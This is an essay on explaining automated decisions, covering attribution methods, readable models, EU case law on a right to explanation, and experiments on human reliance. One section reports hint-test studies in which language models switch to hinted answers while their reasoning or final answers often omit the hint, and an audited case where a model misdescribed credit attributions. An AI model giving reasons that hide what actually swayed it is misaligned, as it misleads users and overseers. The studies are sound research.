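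Suppose the loan applicant learns that their score is 36 and that, near their current income and debt, it rises at a rate of 2 points per thousand euros of income and falls at a rate of 3 points per thousand euros of debt. If they also know that the model is a weighted sum, they can calculate anyone's score. If they know only that the score varies smoothly, they cannot draw any firm conclusion about a person with a debt of 7,000 euros, because a smooth curve can bend arbitrarily sharply right beside the known point.

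Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for SHAP with decision trees, models that apply a chain of tests, such as whether income is above 28. SHAP values are uninformative if the chain can be any length, but informative if the recipient knows a limit on its length. In the loan case, the SHAP values of −10 and −9 depend only on the average score and on how the model scores people with an income of exactly 30 or a debt of exactly 8. A tree with enough tests could score any list of other applicants in any way and still produce the same SHAP values. The result holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help. It also holds for most counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision.

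This seems to conflict with the ratings by Sovrano and colleagues, who gave exact SHAP values five out of five both for including only relevant features and for missing none, compared with two out of five for LIME. But those ratings are the researchers' judgements from reading the literature, and they concern whether the list of features fits the case being explained. Günther and colleagues ask whether the list supports conclusions about any other case, which a person needs in order to plan.

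The proofs cover tables of data, not text or images, and consider only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An explanation that rules nothing out might still be evidence that some behaviour is more likely. Real models are also limited in size. Still, the erratic behaviour that the proofs rely on does occur to some degree. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs to their credit model by about 1 percent, the estimated risk of default moved by nearly 8 percentage points on average. Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as a rough aid for finding bugs. For explanations that someone has to rely on, they recommend adding information about how simple or stable the model is. A lender could, for example, guarantee that 1,000 euros of debt never changes a score by more than 5 points.

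### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that organisations should use models people can read when a decision can seriously harm someone. In Rudin's view, explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. SCHUFA's table of points for twelve criteria and the small lender's formula are both readable models. Lundberg and Lee agree about simple models, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Such a model needs no separate explanation, so nobody has to choose an explainer or check whether its output is faithful.

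The standard defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate, and accuracy matters to applicants too. Pratama and Tseng compared their model, a combination of five others, with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The AUC, the ranking measure Nubank's team also reported, was 0.954 for the combined model and 0.866 for logistic regression. Among 6,517 test applications, logistic regression would have turned away 570 people who repaid their loans, and the combined model only 40. The other 530 would have been better off with a loan than with a refusal they could understand.

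That gap is large, but logistic regression is a basic readable model, and Pratama and Tseng did not test a richer points table or a short decision tree. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that for high-stakes decisions one should always try to build a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and says that most people never try. Added complexity can also bring very little benefit. The combined model caught only six more defaults than a single random forest, an older and simpler method that is also hardly readable. To argue for an opaque model, a lender needs to have tried good readable ones and be able to state how many more people it would wrongly refuse by using them.

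The reply is stronger for images and text. Unlike income or debt, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a weighted sum of a million pixels would be as obscure as a network. LIME therefore uses patches of an image and whole words, but even these are sometimes the wrong units. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because all of it is tinted brown. Rudin does offer examples of readable models in computer vision. But no one has a points table that can do what a chatbot does, and the main candidate for an explanation of a chatbot's output is what the chatbot itself writes.

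### Reasons written by language models

Language models can supply reasons in two ways. They can put another model's attributions into words, or they can explain their own answers.

Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the leading attributions for a loan application and told it to describe them without adding anything. In the case they audited, a 34-year-old earning $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94 percent. The written explanation left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose, though according to the attributions all three lowered it. The text read well and would have passed a casual check. One case with one small model shows that instructions alone do not prevent such errors, but not how often they happen. Pratama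 and Tseng recommend having software compare each factor and its direction with the attributions, and sending a fixed template if they don't match.

When a language model explains its own answer, there are no attributions to compare the explanation with. Many recent models write out a line of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, then ask it again with an addition, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The same test would work on a language model that assesses loan applications. A tester could add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal and, if the verdict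 changes, check whether the chain of thought mentions the manager.

Studies from 2023 found that such text often rationalises an answer after the fact, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the hint test on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

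*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model judged whether the reasoning behind each switch openly relied on the hint. It judged that 70 percent did, ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones.

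The 70 percent figure cannot be compared directly with the 25 and 39 percent reported within the previous year. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 75 percent in Young's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed in between. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Young replaced it with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall figure rose to 83 percent, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 68 to 99. A single percentage for how faithful a model's reasoning is therefore means little without the details of the test.

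The differences between hints are more informative because the same judge assessed them all. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79 percent of the time when it was a supposed leak from the answer key, 54 percent when it was the professor's opinion, and 36 percent when it was a false reminder that the model had chosen this answer before. The reasoning was thus least reliable about social pressure, which ordinary users also apply when they mention what they or their doctor already think.

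Hint tests can only catch influences that a researcher has thought to plant. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, instead translate the model's internal state into words at each step of the reasoning. A classifier trained on these translations then identifies where the written reasoning departs from the computation. The translations are also post-hoc explanations, so their faithfulness needs testing too.

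Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought that precedes it. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words connected with the hint, a cruder measure than the judge, and found them in about 88 percent of the chains of thought and 29 percent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, sorts each case by whether the hint appears in the reasoning, the answer, both or neither. A short answer need not list everything that went into it, so leaving out the hint is not always a fault, but it can leave users with no sign of what swayed the system. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, words connected with the hint appeared in 93 percent of the chains of thought and in none of the answers.

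## The case for a right to an explanation, and the law that grants one

An organisation that uses a large model can seldom give a fully faithful explanation of a single decision, and even an approximate one takes work. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation despite this difficulty. In the European Union, the Court of Justice has recognised such a right, though what it includes is still partly unsettled.

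### Vredenburgh's argument

Most critics of a right to an explanation respond to the defence in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of its cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced after setting out in 2009 to improve its schools. IMPACT scored teachers and helped officials decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

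Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what those in power may do at their own discretion. The limit has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It has to protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and at a cost that nobody affected could reasonably reject. The argument for a right to explanation then runs as follows:

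1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within institutions they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other information or safeguards do.
4. Decision makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these decision makers.

Vredenburgh uses the term "informed self-advocacy" for a cluster of three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell those who make the rules about one's interests and values. Agency, in a narrower sense than Bandura's, is the ability to use the rules to work towards a goal. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. A loan applicant relies on representation when telling the lender that debt counts for too much, on agency when paying off a debt before applying, and on accountability when getting a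 repaid debt removed from the file. Agency and accountability are connected because, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue, long-term plans make sense only where people can get mistakes corrected.

The interest is weighty only in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchical institution, some people make rules for others and know things that the others don't. An institution is non-voluntary if it can coerce people or if it hands out goods that they cannot reasonably do without. A bank qualifies in a society where people need credit to study or buy a home, while a music service presumably does not. The argument does not depend on computers. Vredenburgh's model of an opaque institution is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, where Josef K. never learns the charge and so can neither obey the law nor defend himself.

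Vredenburgh thinks people are owed a normative explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour, because they need one for representation and accountability. Suppose the small lender reveals its formula and explains that it subtracts 3 points per thousand euros of debt because monthly instalments leave borrowers with less money to repay a new loan. An applicant who owes 8,000 euros to their parents and pays no instalments can now argue that this reason does not apply to them, which they would not have thought of from the formula alone.

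To exercise agency, people need a causal explanation of what generally produces the result that the rule rewards. In lending, that result is repayment, so they need to know what helps borrowers repay and what rule the lender applies. Vredenburgh prefers this kind of explanation to a list of changes that would lead the model to approve an application, partly because it gives people less reason to game the rules. For example, an applicant who moves a debt into a spouse's name would gain points without becoming more likely to repay.

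### Whether explanations are the best protection

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that explanations are what protects the interest in self-advocacy, rather than questioning the interest itself. Vredenburgh discusses a case that seems to support them. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All of them used personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father filed a discrimination complaint based on the friend's tip, without any explanation from the employers.

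But Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same limited evidence would not have recognised a possible legal wrong. Similarly, a job applicant who learns that a poor credit score counted against them is unlikely to know that employers use such scores to judge trustworthiness, or that the scores are a doubtful measure of it. Non-experts need to know why a criterion is used before they can see what is wrong with it.

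Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most popular versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what their defenders want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. How rare they are is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the type of error. An audit of a lender's results could reveal that it refuses too many young applicants, but would be much less likely to reveal that one applicant's file still lists a 2,000-euro debt that has been repaid. The applicant would spot that error at once if told what figure the lender used.

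A more basic objection is that the explanations people need may not exist. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that a decision can be at least partly explained by a difference maker, a factor without which it would have gone the other way. Whether anyone can reliably find difference makers for complex models is an open question. Even a correct one may tell people too little. Taylor imagines a mortgage applicant who learns that the lack of a long loan history made the difference. A long history might count because it shows that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. The applicant has to know which it is to judge the decision. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained, and thinks both are misguided.

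Vredenburgh's version of the right partly avoids this problem, because the reasons are supposed to come from people at the lender. They chose what to predict, which data to use and where to set the threshold, and they can be asked to defend those choices. Taylor anticipates this reply and answers that companies usually hide their reasons too. That describes current practice well, but a legal duty could change it. The objection is harder to answer when nobody chose the factor behind a decision. Nubank could defend using transaction records to predict missed payments, but its engineers never decided how much a run of small transfers should count, so they have no reason to give for it.

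*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) replies that a counterfactual explanation can capture difference makers under certain conditions. Such an explanation also takes little compute and does not require examining the model's internals. This answers only part of Taylor's objection, because the mortgage applicant would learn that a longer loan history would have led to approval, but still not why.

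In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk doubts that such statements give people more power at all. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents learn how to keep their child, but they have to take the advice on authority, and the state gains power over their private lives. Pamuk would instead have governments justify the whole system to the public, by standards set through politics. Vredenburgh's normative explanations come close to this, since they also give reasons for rules, but parents facing the loss of a child would still need to know what went into the decision in their own case.

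Taylor proposes instead that we judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or entrenches racism, that is reason enough to act, whatever the reasons for its decisions. Huang and Grote object that this leaves out the individual's agency. A regulator who monitors outcomes may get an unfair lending rule abolished, which matters a great deal, but a refused applicant has no part in that process and learns nothing that would help them plan.

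### Who can use an explanation, and what it costs

Grote and Paulo's *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), as summarised by Huang and Grote, raises a different difficulty. Most people lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly. The proposed remedy is modelled on medicine. Patients do not study a drug's trials before taking it, because independent institutions have checked that it is safe, and such institutions could check decision models in the same way.

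Vredenburgh also turns to experts, but argues that people should have them as free advisers who can explain a decision and help them respond to it. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants were refused for "failure to cooperate" without knowing what that meant. Previously they could call their caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that a single applicant could not. A system can have both inspectors and advisers, but neither can replace the other. An inspector can certify that a model is right 95 percent of the time without knowing whether a particular applicant is among the other 5 percent.

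The burden on decision makers is harder to dismiss. A detailed explanation may be unintelligible, a simple one may leave out what mattered, and one written for each person's needs would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that a high-level description of the rule is often enough. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, an Australian government system spread each person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. It therefore sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who had earned nothing in the fortnights when they claimed. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the system had handled their own case.

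That system used a division that anyone can follow. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies on simplified versions and other explainability methods, and describes such explanations as possible and cheap. The disagreements between LIME and SHAP make this the weakest step in the argument. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. Where the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, the right would even rule out opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. Decisions might then be less accurate, as they were with the simple, readable model in Pratama and Tseng's loan data.

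Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) centre their objection on this drawback. Explanations that serve self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the right criteria have to be discovered along the way, for human decision makers and in a similar way for AI. For example, an employer choosing a research director may recognise the best candidate without being able to state a rule that picks them out. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right, although legality, fairness or trust can justify thorough explanations in some cases. Consumer loans are less open-ended, because the lender knows it is looking for people who will repay, even if it has to discover what predicts repayment.

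Critics also suspect a double standard. Taylor observes that nobody subjected bank managers or actuaries to this level of scrutiny, and that a real right to explanation would mean overhauling banking, medicine, government and policing. Karlan and Kugelberg see no good ground for demanding more justification from automated decisions than from comparable areas of science policy. Vredenburgh can reply that the argument also covers human bureaucracies, some of which already have a duty to give reasons. Lenders in the United States must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, and British employers must give reasons for a dismissal if asked. These duties show that institutions can give a short statement of reasons without too much burden, but they are weaker evidence that institutions could give the fuller account Taylor's mortgage applicant would need.

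### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, has relevant rules in several articles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Case law and practice have to settle how much a human must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated.

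Articles 13 and 15 require organisations to tell people that such automated decision-making exists and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for them. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from someone. At that point it has usually not decided anything, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15(1)(h) applies when a person asks for access to their data, which they can do after an automated decision has gone against them.

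The phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in the GDPR's operative articles. Only recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions a right to obtain an explanation of a decision, and recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no duties of their own. Scholars therefore argued for years about whether the GDPR granted a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

National courts were cautious. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes cases from several countries in which people sought source code or scoring formulas. The courts weighed these requests against companies' commercial interests and generally held that people were not entitled to enough information to recalculate their scores. An appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required disclosure only of the general weight a system gives each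 factor, not of how those factors affected the individual case.

### When a score is already a decision

The credit bureau SCHUFA once argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it supplied scores and banks made the decisions. A person known as OQ challenged this after a lender refused a loan because of a poor assessment from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

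On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise people could have been left without an explanation, because the bank that makes the decision does not know how the score was calculated, and the bureau that does know would have had no duty to explain it.

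Under the ruling, whether a credit bureau has made a decision under Article 22 depends on how the lender uses its score. If the small lender bought the applicant's score of 36 from a bureau and automatically refused everyone below 40, the bureau would have made such a decision. If a loan officer treated the score as one item among many and often departed from it, the bureau probably would not have. An applicant usually cannot tell which of these happened.

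### The refused phone contract

The Court considered what an explanation must contain in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing about 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated CK as not creditworthy enough. CK asked the agency how it had reached this result, and the agency said that trade secrecy protected the details.

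CK won before the Austrian data protection authority and again before the Federal Administrative Court, which held that the agency had not provided meaningful information or properly justified withholding it. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, refused because it thought the agency had provided enough information. CK challenged the refusal in a Viennese court, which asked the Court of Justice what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

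The Court ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and what result it produced for them. The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The Court based this right on Article 22, since someone who does not know the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express a view on it or contest it. This reasoning is close to what Vredenburgh calls accountability.

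An organisation cannot simply hand over its algorithm, because a complex formula or a description of every computational step would not be concise or intelligible to the person receiving it. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

The small lender could tell its applicant, "We recorded an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 8,000. With a debt of 6,000 we would have approved the loan." The Court probably had this kind of answer in mind, and an applicant who had already repaid 2,000 of the 8,000 euros would see immediately that the recorded debt was wrong. But the lender would not have explained why debt should count as it does, and the judgment does not clearly require it to.

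The Court held that a company cannot refuse access merely by invoking trade secrecy, and that national law may not impose a blanket ban on access that would reveal a business secret. But the person is not automatically entitled to see everything. The company must submit the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to disclose. CK had by then been through an authority and three courts over a contract worth 10 euros a month, which few people would do.

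In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify full automation, but people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

### Newer rules for credit and high-risk AI

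Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has let people applying for consumer credit in the EU ask the lender for an explanation whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. They don't have to show that the decision was solely automated. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also give their point of view and request a review by a person. Górski notes that "involves" sets a much lower bar than the test in the SCHUFA case. The applicant whose score went to a loan officer would be covered, however closely the officer followed it.

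The directive still does not define "logic". Górski lists possible meanings, from the mere fact that the lender used an AI system, through the system's input data and the influence of each factor, to the complete set of formulas. Even "the influence of each factor" is ambiguous. The two SHAP calculations for the small lender's applicant put the effect of debt at −9 and −4.5 points, and the directive's wording gives no reason to prefer either.

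Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more areas of life. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, which include systems used in education, employment, public benefits and policing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. As in the credit directive, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. The EU has postponed the rules for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, so the article will have little effect before then.

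The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but Article 86 will rarely help a loan applicant. Under its third paragraph, the article applies "only to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. However, the wording seems to leave Article 86 available for credit assessments that fall outside both that directive and the GDPR's rules.

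### Explaining the mechanism or justifying the result

Górski thinks lawmakers and companies have been looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Explainability methods came from developers, who use them to find bugs and improve models. Górski and colleagues showed lawyers the output of such methods, which was text with some words highlighted. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and did not know what to make of it. A customer who receives a list of weights is in a worse position. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper and the customer learns nothing they can use.

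Górski's remedy uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, or what supports it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the decision follows from them, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind it. A judge who consults an expert cannot just report that the expert has decided, and Górski argues that a bank should not justify a refusal by citing only a credit score either. It should state the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

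In their guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection authorities ask organisations to explain which categories of data they use, why those categories are relevant, how they build a profile and why that profile is relevant to the decision. SCHUFA would then have to answer the person who asked what their flat had to do with their finances, which its published table of points does not explain.

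The comparison with judges also shows that reasons can seem convincing without describing how a decision was made. A judge's written reasons can be sound even if the judge first reached the verdict by intuition, because an appeal court can test them against the law. A lender could likewise cite low income and high debt when its network had in fact reacted to the timing of the applicant's purchases. An applicant who then spent a year paying off debt would do so for nothing. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from a customer's file and the output of explainability tools, supported by logical rules because such models sometimes invent facts. The faulty explanation that Pratama and Tseng audited came from a language model given similar input.

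The judgment in CK's case guards against this by requiring an account of the principles "actually applied". A lender that follows both the Court and Górski would therefore have to find out which factors affected the score and then justify giving them that influence. The small lender can do this in two sentences. A bank that uses a large neural network can defend its choice of data and its threshold, but it still depends on post-hoc explanations for how the network turns the data into a score.

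## What explanations do to people's judgement

Lawmakers who grant a right to an explanation and designers who add explanations to decision aids both assume that people who see why a system gave an answer will notice when the answer is wrong. This plainly holds for a loan applicant who reads that the lender still counts a debt the applicant has repaid. But a doctor who reads a diagnostic aid's reasons for suspecting a rare disease may have nothing to compare them with. Researchers have often tested the assumption on users like the doctor, but far less often on decision subjects like the applicant.

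### Following advice and judging it

Users rely on a system appropriately if they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, which a study can miss if it reports only how many decisions people got right.

Suppose the small lender leaves the final decision to a loan officer, who sees a system's recommendation for each of 100 applicants. The system correctly predicts whether the applicant would repay in 75 cases. The officer follows 60 of the 75 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. The lender then adds explanations, and the officer becomes more trusting of right and wrong recommendations alike. The officer now follows 72 of the right ones but rejects only 5 of the wrong ones, making 77 correct decisions. If the system were right only half the time, the same change in habits would lower the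 number of correct decisions from 60 to 58.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied 240 people who judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations led to more accurate decisions because they made people follow the advice more, but people became no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Results from before the chatbots

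The best-known warning is *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. In the same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" in *To Trust or to Think*. Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice, for example by giving their own answer first. People accepted less wrong advice but had to make more effort. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), however, such measures have reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate, which can happen if people also become warier of good advice.

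In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. AI advice can still help people a great deal, since a weak human judge advised by a strong system usually does better than they would alone but worse than the system would. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further.

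*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made students more confident but not more accurate. The 27 students first answered visual puzzles with a missing panel on their own. They could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heat map of the image regions that had most affected the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after the students saw the AI's answer and was 49 percent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

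Cohen and colleagues then gave harder puzzles to 100 other students, some of whom had help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students without AI solved 25 percent, and the groups with AI solved between 54 and 61 percent, whatever they saw besides its answer. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent for those who saw the probability that the model assigned to each option. With 20 students in each group, the differences in catching errors fell just short of statistical significance.

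### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons are mostly arguments that the answer is correct rather than accounts of how the model reached it. They could therefore help a reader even if they misrepresented that process, as long as bad answers came with visibly bad arguments.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one of the few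 ways a chatbot user can find a mistake.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text that chatbots produce. The participants, in five groups of 25, had all finished high school. Each was given eight problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four of which were correct. Participants knew enough science to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

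| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller. The full reasoning text led people to accept many more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers no matter what they read.

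People who read the argument for the answer rated it as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the reasoning text. But the argument was written afterwards by a different model that had played no part in reaching the answer. People who read the reasoning text judged the answers less accurately when they found it helpful. They then accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent accepted and 67 percent judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

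*How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes a "white-box paradox", in which people tend to trust a system because its logic looks intelligible, whether or not its advice is correct. In earlier work, Fregosi and colleagues found that misleading explanations made people's decisions worse even when the AI's recommendation was accurate.

### Reasons that a reader can check

The clearest evidence that explanations can improve judgement comes from a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and again used an AI that was right on six out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent right. With an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, they got 72.5 percent right, better than the AI's own 60 percent. They followed more of the AI's right answers (89 percent, compared with 63) and corrected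 more of its wrong ones (48 percent, compared with 28). Even with explanations, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the written argument against the text of the question. The puzzle-solvers had to translate sentences into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest made the explanations harder to use. Most of the people judging exam problems lacked the physics or mathematics to check a step. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations seldom help people outperform an AI because they seldom let people verify its answer.

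Ease of checking cannot fully explain the results, though. Students who read human experts' explanations of the same LSAT questions got only 55.5 percent right, even though those explanations were also in words. The puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim to know which difference mattered.

Kim and colleagues also found that clickable sources lowered reliance on wrong answers and raised it on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Even people who know nothing about the subject can use this signal, but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

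People do sometimes use explanations to catch an AI's errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants described doing this by comparing the AI's explanation with the evidence. However, participants reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48 percent of the time) than when it was right (56 percent), even though checking is most useful when the AI is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes scoring a justification by how well it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that raising this score requires relevant information from outside the model.

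By that standard, the small lender's best explanation is the one that states the facts behind the decision. The applicant can check a recorded debt of 8,000 euros against a bank statement, but cannot check a claim that debt lowered their score by 9 points.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

A decision subject, unlike a user, has to choose whether to accept a decision or fight it.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource published the results in a November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged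 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

A fall of 0.8 or 0.9 points is noticeable, but people who got an explanation were still on average more inclined to appeal than not. The averages don't show whether most people became slightly less keen to appeal or a minority dropped the idea altogether. The participants also had nothing at stake, so their answers are only a rough guide to what real litigants would do.

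The release presents the finding as good news for the legitimacy of courts, but whether it is good for the losing party depends on the ruling. Suppose that 10 out of 100 rulings are wrong, and that an explanation reduces the share of losing parties who appeal from 60 to 50 percent, whether or not the ruling is right. The explanation then prevents nine pointless appeals and one justified appeal. Nine people save the fees and months of worry, and one is left with a wrong judgment that a higher court might have overturned. That may be acceptable for parking fines but probably isn't for child custody. A better explanation would lower appeals among the 90 people with sound rulings and raise them among the other 10.

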